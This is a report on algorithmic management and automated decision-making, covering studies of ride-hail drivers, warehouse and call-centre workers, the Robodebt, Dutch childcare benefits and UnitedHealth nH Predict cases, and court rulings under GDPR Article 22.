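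Short experiments also miss effects that build up over months. Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked for about an hour, which was hardly long enough for most of them to become bored, lose a skill or learn the system's quirks. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used hospital system that raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Staff who see that many alerts may stop reading them, including the correct ones. The paper also describes a large trial in which caseworkers largely ignored recommendations on which employment programme would suit each jobseeker.

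Laboratory participants don't have a supervisor. A claims handler with sixty files to finish by five o'clock may agree with the software because checking would make her miss her target, or because she has to explain overrides but not approvals. She may even know that the software is wrong. An experimenter who paid her for accuracy and set no time limit would conclude that she has excellent judgement.

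## Workplace studies of managers and workers under algorithmic management

A claims handler who agrees with the software only to meet her target is unlikely to say so in a company survey. Researchers are more likely to learn this from long interviews or workers' online forums. Their studies mostly cover people whom software directs or rates all day, such as drivers, warehouse workers and call-centre agents. Authority in these jobs can shift while job titles stay the same, for example when a supervisor can still correct a score but can no longer explain it.

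### Drivers and their app

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) coined the term "algorithmic management" in *Working with Machines*. They interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers in 13 American cities, as well as 12 passengers, and read drivers' forums and the companies' official posts. Each city had only a few managers for hundreds or thousands of drivers, so software did most of what a dispatcher or supervisor would have done.

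*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) divides algorithmic control into directing, evaluating and disciplining workers. The drivers' app did all three. It sent drivers ride requests and gave them about 15 seconds to accept each one. It recorded each driver's acceptance rate and passengers' ratings out of five. Drivers with low ratings or acceptance rates could face a review or immediately lose access to the app.

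Drivers were formally independent contractors who could let any request lapse, but doing so lowered their acceptance rate, which could count against them. Every refusal lowered the rate, whatever the reason. Some women drivers refused male passengers without a photograph at night, and a technical fault sometimes left drivers only a few seconds to respond. A human dispatcher could have excused these refusals. Drivers emailed the companies to explain, but often got no reply.

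The app also had a map of areas where high demand had raised fares. More than half of the drivers ignored it. The higher fare could disappear before they arrived, or they might get a request from outside the area at the normal price. One driver, who had lived in his city for 35 years, trusted his own knowledge instead. Drivers faced no penalty for ignoring the map, which may partly explain why they followed it less than they followed the assignments.

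The companies told drivers that requests went to the nearest car, but assignments also depended on other factors, including how long a driver had been logged in. Drivers were more willing to accept an inconvenient request if they could make sense of it. One sometimes drove as far as 17 miles to a passenger because hardly anyone else was working. Another refused a pick-up more than ten minutes away because he could see three cars close to the passenger and assumed that the system had made a mistake, though an explanation might have changed his mind. Explanations did little to improve accuracy in laboratory experiments, but they could still make people more willing to cooperate.

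Some drivers had worked out more of the rules than others. One knew that Lyft searched a wider area the longer he waited, so he switched the app off and on at traffic lights to avoid distant requests. Drivers who didn't know this either made the long trips or lowered their acceptance rate by refusing them. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016), a nine-month study of Uber drivers, similarly concluded that Uber's control over drivers depended on the company knowing more than they did.

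Most of the drivers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed were satisfied with their control over assignments. One of the exceptions also drove a taxi. The taxi company's system showed him all the waiting requests, and he knew that certain districts produced many airport trips at about four o'clock on Thursdays. With Uber and Lyft he could wait in those districts but couldn't choose the trips, so his knowledge was much less useful. Lee and colleagues suggest that the other drivers were content because they could choose their hours, or because they had never used another system. If the second explanation is right, workers' satisfaction doesn't reliably indicate how much authority they have lost.

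Passengers' ratings replaced a supervisor's opinion. Drivers complained that passengers marked them down for traffic jams and high fares, and many thought passengers rated them as strictly as films or restaurants, though most of the passengers said they were more lenient with drivers. Drivers with an average below 4.7 worried about losing their jobs. A single one-star rating brings a driver's average down to 4.6 after nine five-star ratings, but only to 4.96 after 99. This probably explains why experienced drivers with safe averages stopped caring much about individual passengers.

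### Games with the scanner

Supervisors on the floor and software both manage warehouse workers. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports a two-year study of workers at Amazon's American warehouses, based on three online communities and interviews with 16 workers from 16 sites. Workers scan each item they handle, and software uses the scans to calculate an hourly rate. In online discussions, workers said that Amazon expected new pickers, who fetch goods from the shelves, to handle more than 200 items an hour, and 420 in busy seasons, or one every eight or nine seconds. If the scans stop for more than a few minutes, the system records "time off task". One worker said that more than two hours of this led to instant dismissal.

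Workers had several tricks for improving their figures:

- A picker printed the barcodes for items and their shelves, then scanned them in one place instead of walking to each shelf to scan it.
- A worker with ten copies of a book scanned the book and the shelf ten times in a row, then put all ten away together. The system recorded ten very fast items.
- Pickers who got a route with too much walking logged out for five minutes, until the system gave the route to somebody else.
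- A worker who wanted a short rest asked a friend to process an item at his station before the gap became long enough to count.

Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks with the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy described after working in a factory. He and his coworkers tried to beat their quotas, partly for bonus pay but largely because winning made dull work bearable. By playing, they also accepted the quota as the target to beat. Cheon and Erickson argue that many of the tricks at Amazon likewise combine resistance with consent, because they keep productivity high.

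This describes the worker with ten books well, because that worker does save time. It is less convincing for the picker who abandons a bad route, because someone else then has to walk it and Amazon ships no more than before. The tricks also distort the recorded times. If Amazon uses those times to set its targets, the job will become harder for workers who don't know the tricks.

### Managers who correct the record

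In *Technology and the labour process*, a study of Indian warehouses, Nataraj et al. (2025) found that supervisors at Amazon still mattered a great deal to the workers, although some writers expect digital surveillance to make human supervisors less important or even obsolete. The software directed and evaluated workers, but managers had a say in discipline. When the record showed a gap, the manager asked what had happened and could clear it or issue a warning. Cheon and Erickson call a manager in this role a "context prober".

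Managers' judgement can protect workers from the software's errors. In one case the system recorded an hour of a woman's work as a break, and her managers believed her when she told them it was wrong. She felt lucky to have a decent relationship with them and said other workers could have problems. The software's errors therefore make workers more dependent on their supervisor's goodwill. Workers also complained that some managers used the tracking to give people a hard time.

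Managers have their own performance figures to protect, such as throughput per hour, which is the number of items a team handles divided by the hours it works. If a team handles 9,000 items in 100 hours, its throughput is 90 items per hour, but hiding ten of those hours raises the figure to 100. One worker said that managers did hide hours in this way. Cheon and Erickson interviewed no managers, who might have described some of these changes to the hours as corrections.

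Whoever defines the rate affects more workers than a manager who excuses a gap. One worker explained that 15-minute breaks counted towards the time in which workers had to meet their rate. If the rate is 200 items an hour, a worker who takes one such break in four hours has to work at about 213 an hour for the rest of the time to reach 800. Somebody decided to count breaks this way for the whole workforce, and a supervisor who corrects faulty records doesn't change that decision.

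In their research review *Algorithmic management in a work context*, Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues (2021) argue that managers as a group gain control over workers, while individual managers may lose power. Scheduling software, for example, makes it easier for shops to assign shifts at short notice. But when software makes a decision alone, managers can influence that decision mainly while the software is being designed. If an outside supplier runs the software, the firm's managers may be unable to adjust it or find out how it works.

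Like Catalini and colleagues, Jarrahi and colleagues worry that people won't learn from decisions that software makes for them. They cite a 2021 study by Lin and colleagues, in which software helped recruiters find new groups of candidates, but the recruiters had too little control over its criteria. The recruiters tended to accept good recommendations and sometimes missed the chance to develop their own strategies.

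Call-centre supervisors may also have to explain scores they didn't give. They used to judge agents by listening to a sample of calls, but software can now score every call and analyse its emotional tone. Social Europe's *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* draws on a survey of more than 700 workers in November 2025 and interviews with union representatives at eight British call centres. According to the representatives, scores for tone could affect agents' variable pay by up to 40%. Some agents' scores had dropped without explanation. Managers and outside suppliers typically said the software analysed only the technical content of calls, but many managers seemed to have a limited understanding of it.

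In some of these call centres, agents could ask a manager, who could listen to the call, to review a bad score. Agents felt less negative about the software where they could challenge scores and managers could correct mistakes. This doesn't show that the corrected scores were more accurate.

### Distant from a decision but still involved

Bader and Kaiser (2019), in *Algorithmic decision-making*, studied a telecommunications company that introduced software to recommend decisions. They found that people became detached from decisions in place and time, and that people's own reasoning mattered less. But people also remained attached to decisions because they were close to the people or equipment involved, had to take part, or had feelings about the result.

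Suppose software at a phone company recommends ending a customer's contract. Somebody in another city chose the software's criteria last year, and the account manager can't follow how it reached the recommendation. She is detached from the decision in these respects, but the customer has her phone number, the case stays open until she clicks a button, and she feels bad about clicking it.

Bader and Kaiser report three effects when the human and software parts of a decision were out of balance. The account manager's possible reactions illustrate them:

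- **Deferred decisions.** She leaves the case open because she doesn't agree with the recommendation but doesn't want to explain why.
- **Workarounds.** She gives the customer a new contract through another department, whose cases the software doesn't cover.
- **Manipulated data.** She changes an entry in the customer's record until the software recommends keeping him.

Amazon's workers described real workarounds when they printed barcodes, and manipulated data when they said that managers hid hours.

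In Bader and Kaiser's view, the user interface, the screen that presents the decision, connects people's decisions with the software's. Its design determines, for instance, whether a customer keeps or loses his contract while a manager hesitates.

These reactions also make disagreement hard to detect. Zara and Zalando could count how often their managers rejected a price, but a company can't easily count altered records or cases quietly moved elsewhere. A low override rate may therefore mean that people agree with the system, or that they are disagreeing with it in less visible ways.

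### What workers gain

Drivers valued being able to choose when and where they worked. They used passengers' ratings to decide whom to trust, and drivers' ratings made passengers feel safer. The lack of a supervisor could be an advantage for people who fitted a few trips around another job.

A rule can also protect workers from a biased supervisor. An Amazon worker who doesn't get on with her manager would be better off if software reliably excused gaps caused by a broken conveyor belt. A call-centre supervisor who listens to five calls may happen to choose an agent's worst five, which can't happen when software scores every call. But if the software misjudges an agent's accent, as some union representatives feared, it may mark the agent down on every call. None of these studies compared the same workers under a biased supervisor and under a rule, so they suggest why workers might prefer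 the rule but don't show how many do.

### Strain, and how far the cases generalise

Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) uses a 2024 survey of European employees to study how their well-being relates to software that allocates tasks, sets working hours or monitors performance. Employees under such software reported more demanding and, in particular, more intense work. They were also more likely to have job strain, meaning that the demands of a job exceed resources such as autonomy and support. The association was strongest for automated scheduling and performance monitoring, and weakest for task allocation.

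Monitoring was also linked to more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement among people who already had strained jobs. These outcomes were worse than the separate associations for strain and monitoring would suggest. Suppose strain goes with 10 extra points on an exhaustion scale and monitoring with 2. Someone with both might then have 13 extra points instead of the expected 12. Eurofound describes this additional effect as small. Task allocation made no such difference, and automated scheduling slightly reduced the harm in strained jobs, though that result was only marginally significant.

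These are associations, and employers may choose to monitor jobs that were already stressful, such as call-centre work. But they are consistent with the interviews with Amazon's workers, who complained more about the rate on the screen than about software telling them what to do next. Having a human manager may not prevent this strain. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) found that most algorithmic management assists managers rather than replacing them, but that it often intensifies work despite their oversight.

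The effects also vary between countries. Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, found that some forms of digital monitoring and algorithmic management were associated with less autonomy and more intense work, but almost only in central and eastern EU countries. In western EU countries, job quality was generally no worse where these practices were used. They think labour market institutions explain the contrast. That is plausible, but countries with different institutions may also automate different jobs, or automate them in different ways.

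The warehouse study may not apply to European workplaces, or even to all of Amazon's. Its 16 interviewees came from forums where people discuss the tracking system, and many others refused to talk, often because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. The study of drivers is more than ten years old, and 19 of its 21 drivers worked part time. Workers on other platforms may face closer monitoring. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, a survey of people who work online through platforms, three-quarters reported constant time tracking and half reported screen surveillance.

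Managers who use data for their own decisions may keep more authority than an Amazon warehouse supervisor, who can't decide to do without the hourly rate. Gressel (2019), in *Management Decision Making in the Age of Big Data*, interviewed 25 managers, executives and analysts at nine organisations in New Zealand. How much they relied on data or on their own judgement depended on the decision, their preferences and their surroundings.

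Employers can also involve workers before they introduce a system. Social Europe describes an OECD experiment at three German manufacturing firms, where workers, managers and works councils discussed how to design new technology. They could produce designs that they or the researchers judged good for job quality without giving up the productivity gains.

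## Official inquiries and lawsuits over automated decisions that went wrong

Inquiries and courts can make witnesses testify and organisations hand over internal documents. This helps them explain why an organisation keeps using a system for years after people have pointed out that its results are wrong, which interviews with workers rarely do. The three cases here differ in what work was left to people. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software replaced most of the checking that officials had done. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials checked files that a model had selected. At the American insurer UnitedHealth, doctors formally make the decisions that patients are now challenging in court.

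Official inquiries and lawsuits are most useful for finding out who designed a bad rule, who could have stopped it, who objected and what happened to the objections. We can't use them to estimate how often automated decisions go wrong, or whether people would have made fewer mistakes without the software, because correct decisions rarely lead to an inquiry or a lawsuit.

### Robodebt

Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office's records covered a whole year. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the two using a method called income averaging to find people it had overpaid. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the department divided a person's yearly income by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result didn't match what they had reported.

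Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefit, correctly reporting no income. Her A$13,000 in earnings averages A$500 a fortnight over the year, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the department will calculate that it overpaid her by A$200 each time and ask for A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

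Averaging income works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people who move on and off benefits usually don't. A mismatch between the two records still justified asking questions, because some people had under-reported their income. In the past, an officer investigated the mismatch and could ask the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, people had to find the payslips themselves, sometimes from five or six years earlier, and the department used the average if they couldn't. The online version of 2016 removed most of the officers' work, and the number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. Keeping the officers would not have been enough without a better rule, because officers handled cases in the first version and could also fall back on averaging.

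According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the department developed the proposal and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. Ministers and the heads of the two departments involved could have stopped it at any point. They had plenty of warnings:

- In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging didn't fit the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet left this out.
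- In early 2017, a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned the head of Human Services that the scheme was producing wrong debts. It continued.
- The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 but mostly recommended clearer communication and better support. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, describes the Commission's later comments on the Ombudsman's office as damning.
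- Renee Leon, who took over as head of Human Services in 2017, testified that the minister Stuart Robert at first dismissed her calls to end the scheme. The Goulburn Post also reports the Commission's finding that he had defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics he knew could not be right. Robert says that he worked hard to get legal advice and close the scheme down.

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme survived numerous rulings against the use of averaging at the first level of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against benefit decisions. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The department didn't appeal, though an appeal might have produced a public ruling from a higher level. Someone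 who challenged her debt could therefore have it cancelled while the department sent the same letter to thousands of others.

In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that an average was not enough to establish a debt, and it stopped raising debts on averages alone. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government had collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

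The Robodebt case was settled in 2020 for A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, with only A$112 million in compensation. The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Commission's 2023 verdict that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal". After the Commission revealed how much officials knew, the victims' lawyers reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

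### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the Tax Administration paid working parents most of their childcare costs in advance, and the parents paid the rest. From 2013, the agency used a model trained on earlier applications to score new ones for risk, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model unlawfully discriminated by considering whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. It fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million the following year. Such a model can do harm even if officials treat every file they receive in the same way. Suppose that one form in five contains a small mistake, regardless of the applicant's nationality, and the model sends officials 5% of the forms from Dutch citizens and 10% from foreigners. Officials will then find mistakes by 1% of the Dutch parents and 2%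 of the foreign ones, and may conclude that foreigners need more checking.

A mistake could force a family to repay its entire childcare subsidy. For example, if a parent received €9,000 towards a €10,000 childcare bill but could prove that she had paid only €900 of the remaining €1,000, the Tax Administration would reclaim the whole €9,000. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that from 2012 the Tax Administration regarded parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own share, and that it stopped their benefit without giving reasons.

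More careful human review could have made things worse under this rule, because a careful official was more likely to notice the missing €100 but had hardly any discretion over what the mistake would cost the family.

A fraud team also chose some of the best-known victims without using the model, so getting rid of the software would not have helped them. The team looked for childcare agencies it suspected of helping parents cheat, then stopped the benefits of the agencies' customers. In 2014 it did this to about 300 parents who used one agency in Eindhoven.

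Parliament passed the law behind this policy, the Tax Administration interpreted it strictly, and politicians demanded tougher action in 2013 after news that gangs had been claiming benefits in the names of Bulgarians. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, could have stopped the full clawbacks but upheld them for years. In October 2019 it decided that the Tax Administration could reduce the amount it reclaimed in proportion to the mistake. DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) summarises the parliamentary committee's conclusion that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part.

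People inside and outside the government had objected long before that. The lawyer Eva González Pérez fought for the parents in Eindhoven and, according to the Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English*, used internal documents to expose the affair. In 2017 the National Ombudsman called for compensation for these parents. In the same year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Tax Administration, wrote a memo that reached the same conclusion. Her superiors did not act on it, and it became public only in 2020. (In 2024 she became the junior minister responsible for compensating the victims.)

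The committee published its report, *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), in December 2020. It concluded that the government had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and that an innocent administrative error could set off a fraud investigation, as The Independent reported. The government resigned a month later. DutchNews' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reported that at least 10,000 people had been wrongly labelled as fraudsters, but the government has since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims. The government promised each family at least €30,000.

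A second inquiry looked at how the government fought fraud more generally. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) reports that the inquiry found digitisation and budget cuts had reduced help for people who struggled with forms, while stricter laws had led agencies to punish innocent mistakes more harshly. These broader findings make it difficult to blame the benefits scandal mainly on one model. The article also attributes the removal of hundreds of children from their homes to the scandal, but this is hard to verify because some of these families might have lost their children anyway.

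### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the American government's health insurance for older people. A patient who leaves hospital after a fall may need a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer decides whether to pay and for how long. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which compares the patient with similar earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how long she will stay.

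In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out their main allegation, that the company used nH Predict instead of doctors to decide how much care to cover. *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), by their lawyers Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, also alleges that the company disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from the program's recommendations. The health news outlet STAT had reported in 2023 that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

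UnitedHealth Group gives its own account in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). NaviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who can approve care. If a coordinator can't tell whether the insurance covers a patient's stay, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed doctors. Only the directors can refuse payment, and the company says they do so by applying the government's criteria to the individual patient, without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use nH Predict to help plan for the patient's return home, for instance by arranging home care in time.

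The company also acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. This could matter a good deal even if the rest of its account is true, because the program could influence when a patient loses her coverage without making any decision about it. If the program predicts a stay of 14 days, for example, the coordinator might schedule a review for day 12. The doctor who gets the case may never see the prediction and may judge the patient's records fairly, but if the prediction had been 25 days, the review might not have happened until day 23. The company says coordinators use their clinical judgement to set the schedule.

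The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. People sometimes repeat this as a 90% error rate, although it covers only the denials that patients appealed. If 1,000 patients receive a denial, ten appeal and nine win, the reversal rate is 90%, but we don't know whether the other 990 denials were correct. Some of those patients may have had weak cases, and others may have been too ill to appeal. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and says that part of it seems to rest on data for the whole market.

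The other figure is the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay, which rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. Riebel and colleagues take it from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024) notes that the rate rose as the company was introducing automated processes. But naviHealth took over the management of this care in July 2019, bringing its own staff, training and targets as well as its software. The company also says that it doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, which also provide care after a hospital stay. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how much the program contributed.

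The plaintiffs also say that winning an appeal is of little use because the company soon issues another denial. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) gives the dates for one patient, Frank Perry. He received a notice on 10 May 2023 that his coverage would end, and a reviewer overturned it on 13 May. He received a second notice on 15 May and lost two appeals against it. The dates fit the plaintiffs' description, although the failed appeals suggest that the second denial may have been correct. One patient's case can't show whether the company does this systematically, and the company denies that it does.

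If it does, appeals would change as little as the tribunal rulings did in Australia. The judge, John Tunheim, took the allegation seriously enough to let the plaintiffs sue before completing the four levels of appeal. At that stage he had to assume that their allegations were true, so his decision is not a finding against the company. He dismissed five of their seven claims because federal law overrides them. The remaining two mainly concern whether the company kept the promise in its insurance contract that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

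The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) left that question for later but gave the plaintiffs access to much of the evidence they would need. UnitedHealth must hand over documents about the program's purpose, its internal AI review board, and how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors. It does not have to hand over the source code or data. That limit seems reasonable in this case, since a coordinator's targets may reveal more about her freedom to disagree than the program's code would.

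The court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs may sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives them until 31 December 2026 to ask for this, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare in July about new inspector general reports on such denials.

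### Who took the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame, even if they had little power to prevent the failure. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, yet much of the blame fell on the operators who had trusted the light.

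Robodebt doesn't fit this description well, because the software left hardly any operators to blame. The Royal Commission instead criticised senior officials and several former ministers, including Scott Morrison, who had proposed the scheme and later became prime minister. Morrison rejected the findings. In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of Human Services, had breached the code of conduct.

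The Dutch parliamentary committee spread responsibility so widely that it was hard to say what any one person should answer for, and the officials who checked parents' files did not become the main culprits. The whole government resigned, but Mark Rutte was prime minister again after the next election.

In both countries, people on benefits were the first to take the blame. Officials treated them as cheats and left them to prove otherwise, sometimes when they no longer had the documents they needed. Elish had in mind pilots and operators, who have at least some control over the system. The parents and jobseekers had none, and they also had to pay, so her idea fits them only if we extend it to the people a decision concerns.

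People can also shift blame onto the software. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, notes that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. An employee can then say that she followed the system, while her employer says that it only advised her. This motive differs from automation bias, because someone can suspect that the advice is wrong and still find it safer to follow. Albright found that risk scores gave lenient bail judges similar cover.

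UnitedHealth's medical directors are the closest match to Elish's operators, because the company's defence is that they make every denial themselves. They haven't taken the blame so far, because the patients sued the company and not its doctors. Whether they would deserve blame depends on what the court finds about their work. If they study each patient's records and reach their own conclusions, they are responsible for their mistakes. If targets and review dates leave them little real choice, the contract's promise that physicians decide protects the insurer more than the patient.

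## Laws and rulings that require a human decision

UnitedHealth promises in its contract that clinical staff and physicians will decide about a patient's care. In some places, the law gives borrowers, drivers and employees a similar guarantee, whatever their contracts say. A company can nominally meet such a guarantee by having somebody click a button, so courts and regulators have had to decide how much that person must do for the decision to count as a human one.

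### Article 22 of the GDPR

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It restricts automated decisions when three conditions hold, which Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, sets out:

- An organisation has made a decision about an individual.
- It based the decision solely on automated processing.
- The decision has legal effects for that person or affects her in a similarly significant way.

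The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision the article covers. A discount on a winter coat would normally fall outside the article, because every customer gets the same price and the effect on each of them is small.

GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives the full text, including three exceptions. An organisation may automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such a decision must contain suitable safeguards.

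Article 22 therefore allows a bank to involve people at very different points. If an employee properly examines every loan application before the bank refuses it, the article doesn't apply. If software refuses applications under one of the exceptions, an employee may have to examine only the cases of people who object. If the software refuses 1,000 people and 20 object, an employee examines those 20 cases and nobody examines the other 980, although some of those refusals may also be wrong.

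The article's reach depends largely on the word "solely". In joint guidelines revised in February 2018, the EU's national data protection authorities rejected a literal reading, under which a bank could avoid the article by paying someone to press "confirm" 1,000 times. They wrote that an organisation can't escape the article by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't bind the courts. If courts applied them strictly, managers who approved dismissals the way Zalando's managers may approve prices, with thousands in one batch, would be unlikely to meet them.

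### When the score is the decision

The authorities' guidelines deal with a single organisation that has both the software and the reviewer, but in consumer lending a credit agency usually calculates the score and a bank makes the decision. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court (the CJEU), concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to delete some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but refused to disclose which facts it had used and how much each counted, because it considered this a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

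A German court saw that if SCHUFA's credit score did not count as an automated decision, the loan applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly". It relied on the German court's finding that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that companies could otherwise circumvent Article 22 by treating the score as mere preparation. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, points out that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. This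 helps people who wouldn't think to object because they don't know that software decided their case.

The court looked at who had what economists call real authority, and ignored who had the formal right to decide. Its evidence has a weakness, because a bank whose staff study every file might also refuse nearly everyone with a low score. An article on Verfassungsblog also questions whether a score is a decision. Under the court's approach, the same score may be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to one bank and only information when SCHUFA sends it to another, so SCHUFA's duties depend on how its customers behave. Although this is awkward for SCHUFA, the alternative would have been worse for the borrower.

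Suppliers of other scores could face the same question. If European employers used a job test like the one in Hoffman and colleagues' study and almost never interviewed anyone with a red rating, the test's supplier might be making an automated decision about every applicant.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what a company must tell people about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Sending a formula isn't enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

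### Uber, Ola and the symbolic reviewer

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Unlike the SCHUFA case, where the ruling did not depend on how carefully anyone at the bank had looked at the file, this one required the court to consider a reviewer's work. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and specialist staff then investigated. A lower court had accepted this in 2021.

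The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, and that the drivers had had no proper chance to give their side. It concluded that the human involvement was not much more than symbolic, which made these automated decisions under Article 22. A company that wants to rely on its reviewers therefore has to be able to prove what they do, which is difficult if it has recorded only their clicks.

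In parallel cases about drivers' access to information, the court also treated the automated allocation of trips as a decision with significant effects, so Article 22 covered much more than dismissal. Ola had to explain how it used its fraud scores and earnings profiles. A driver receives many trip offers a day, and no company could have an employee consider each one, so the useful rights for these decisions are the right to an explanation and the right to contest the result.

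A much larger case about deactivation ended, for now, in August 2026, when the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority, explains that a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers (171 according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). The Dutch authority handled the complaint because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

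According to the CNIL, the Dutch authority found that no human had intervened when Uber temporarily deactivated accounts over suspected fraud, or deactivated them temporarily or permanently over low ratings. A driver with a blocked account can't earn on the platform, so the effect was significant. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that the authority also found Uber had not properly told drivers that software was making these decisions.

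Uber denies part of this and said it would appeal. In CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 whom it deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the fraud suspensions and every other year from 2018 to 2022. But if Uber can show that a person approved the permanent deactivations, the dispute will become much more like the one in Amsterdam, about whether that person did enough.

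IO+ calculates that the fine was 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025; the GDPR allows up to 4%. None of the money goes to the drivers, who had complained six years earlier. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that had helped them get their data, told Reuters it was preparing a class action for compensation.

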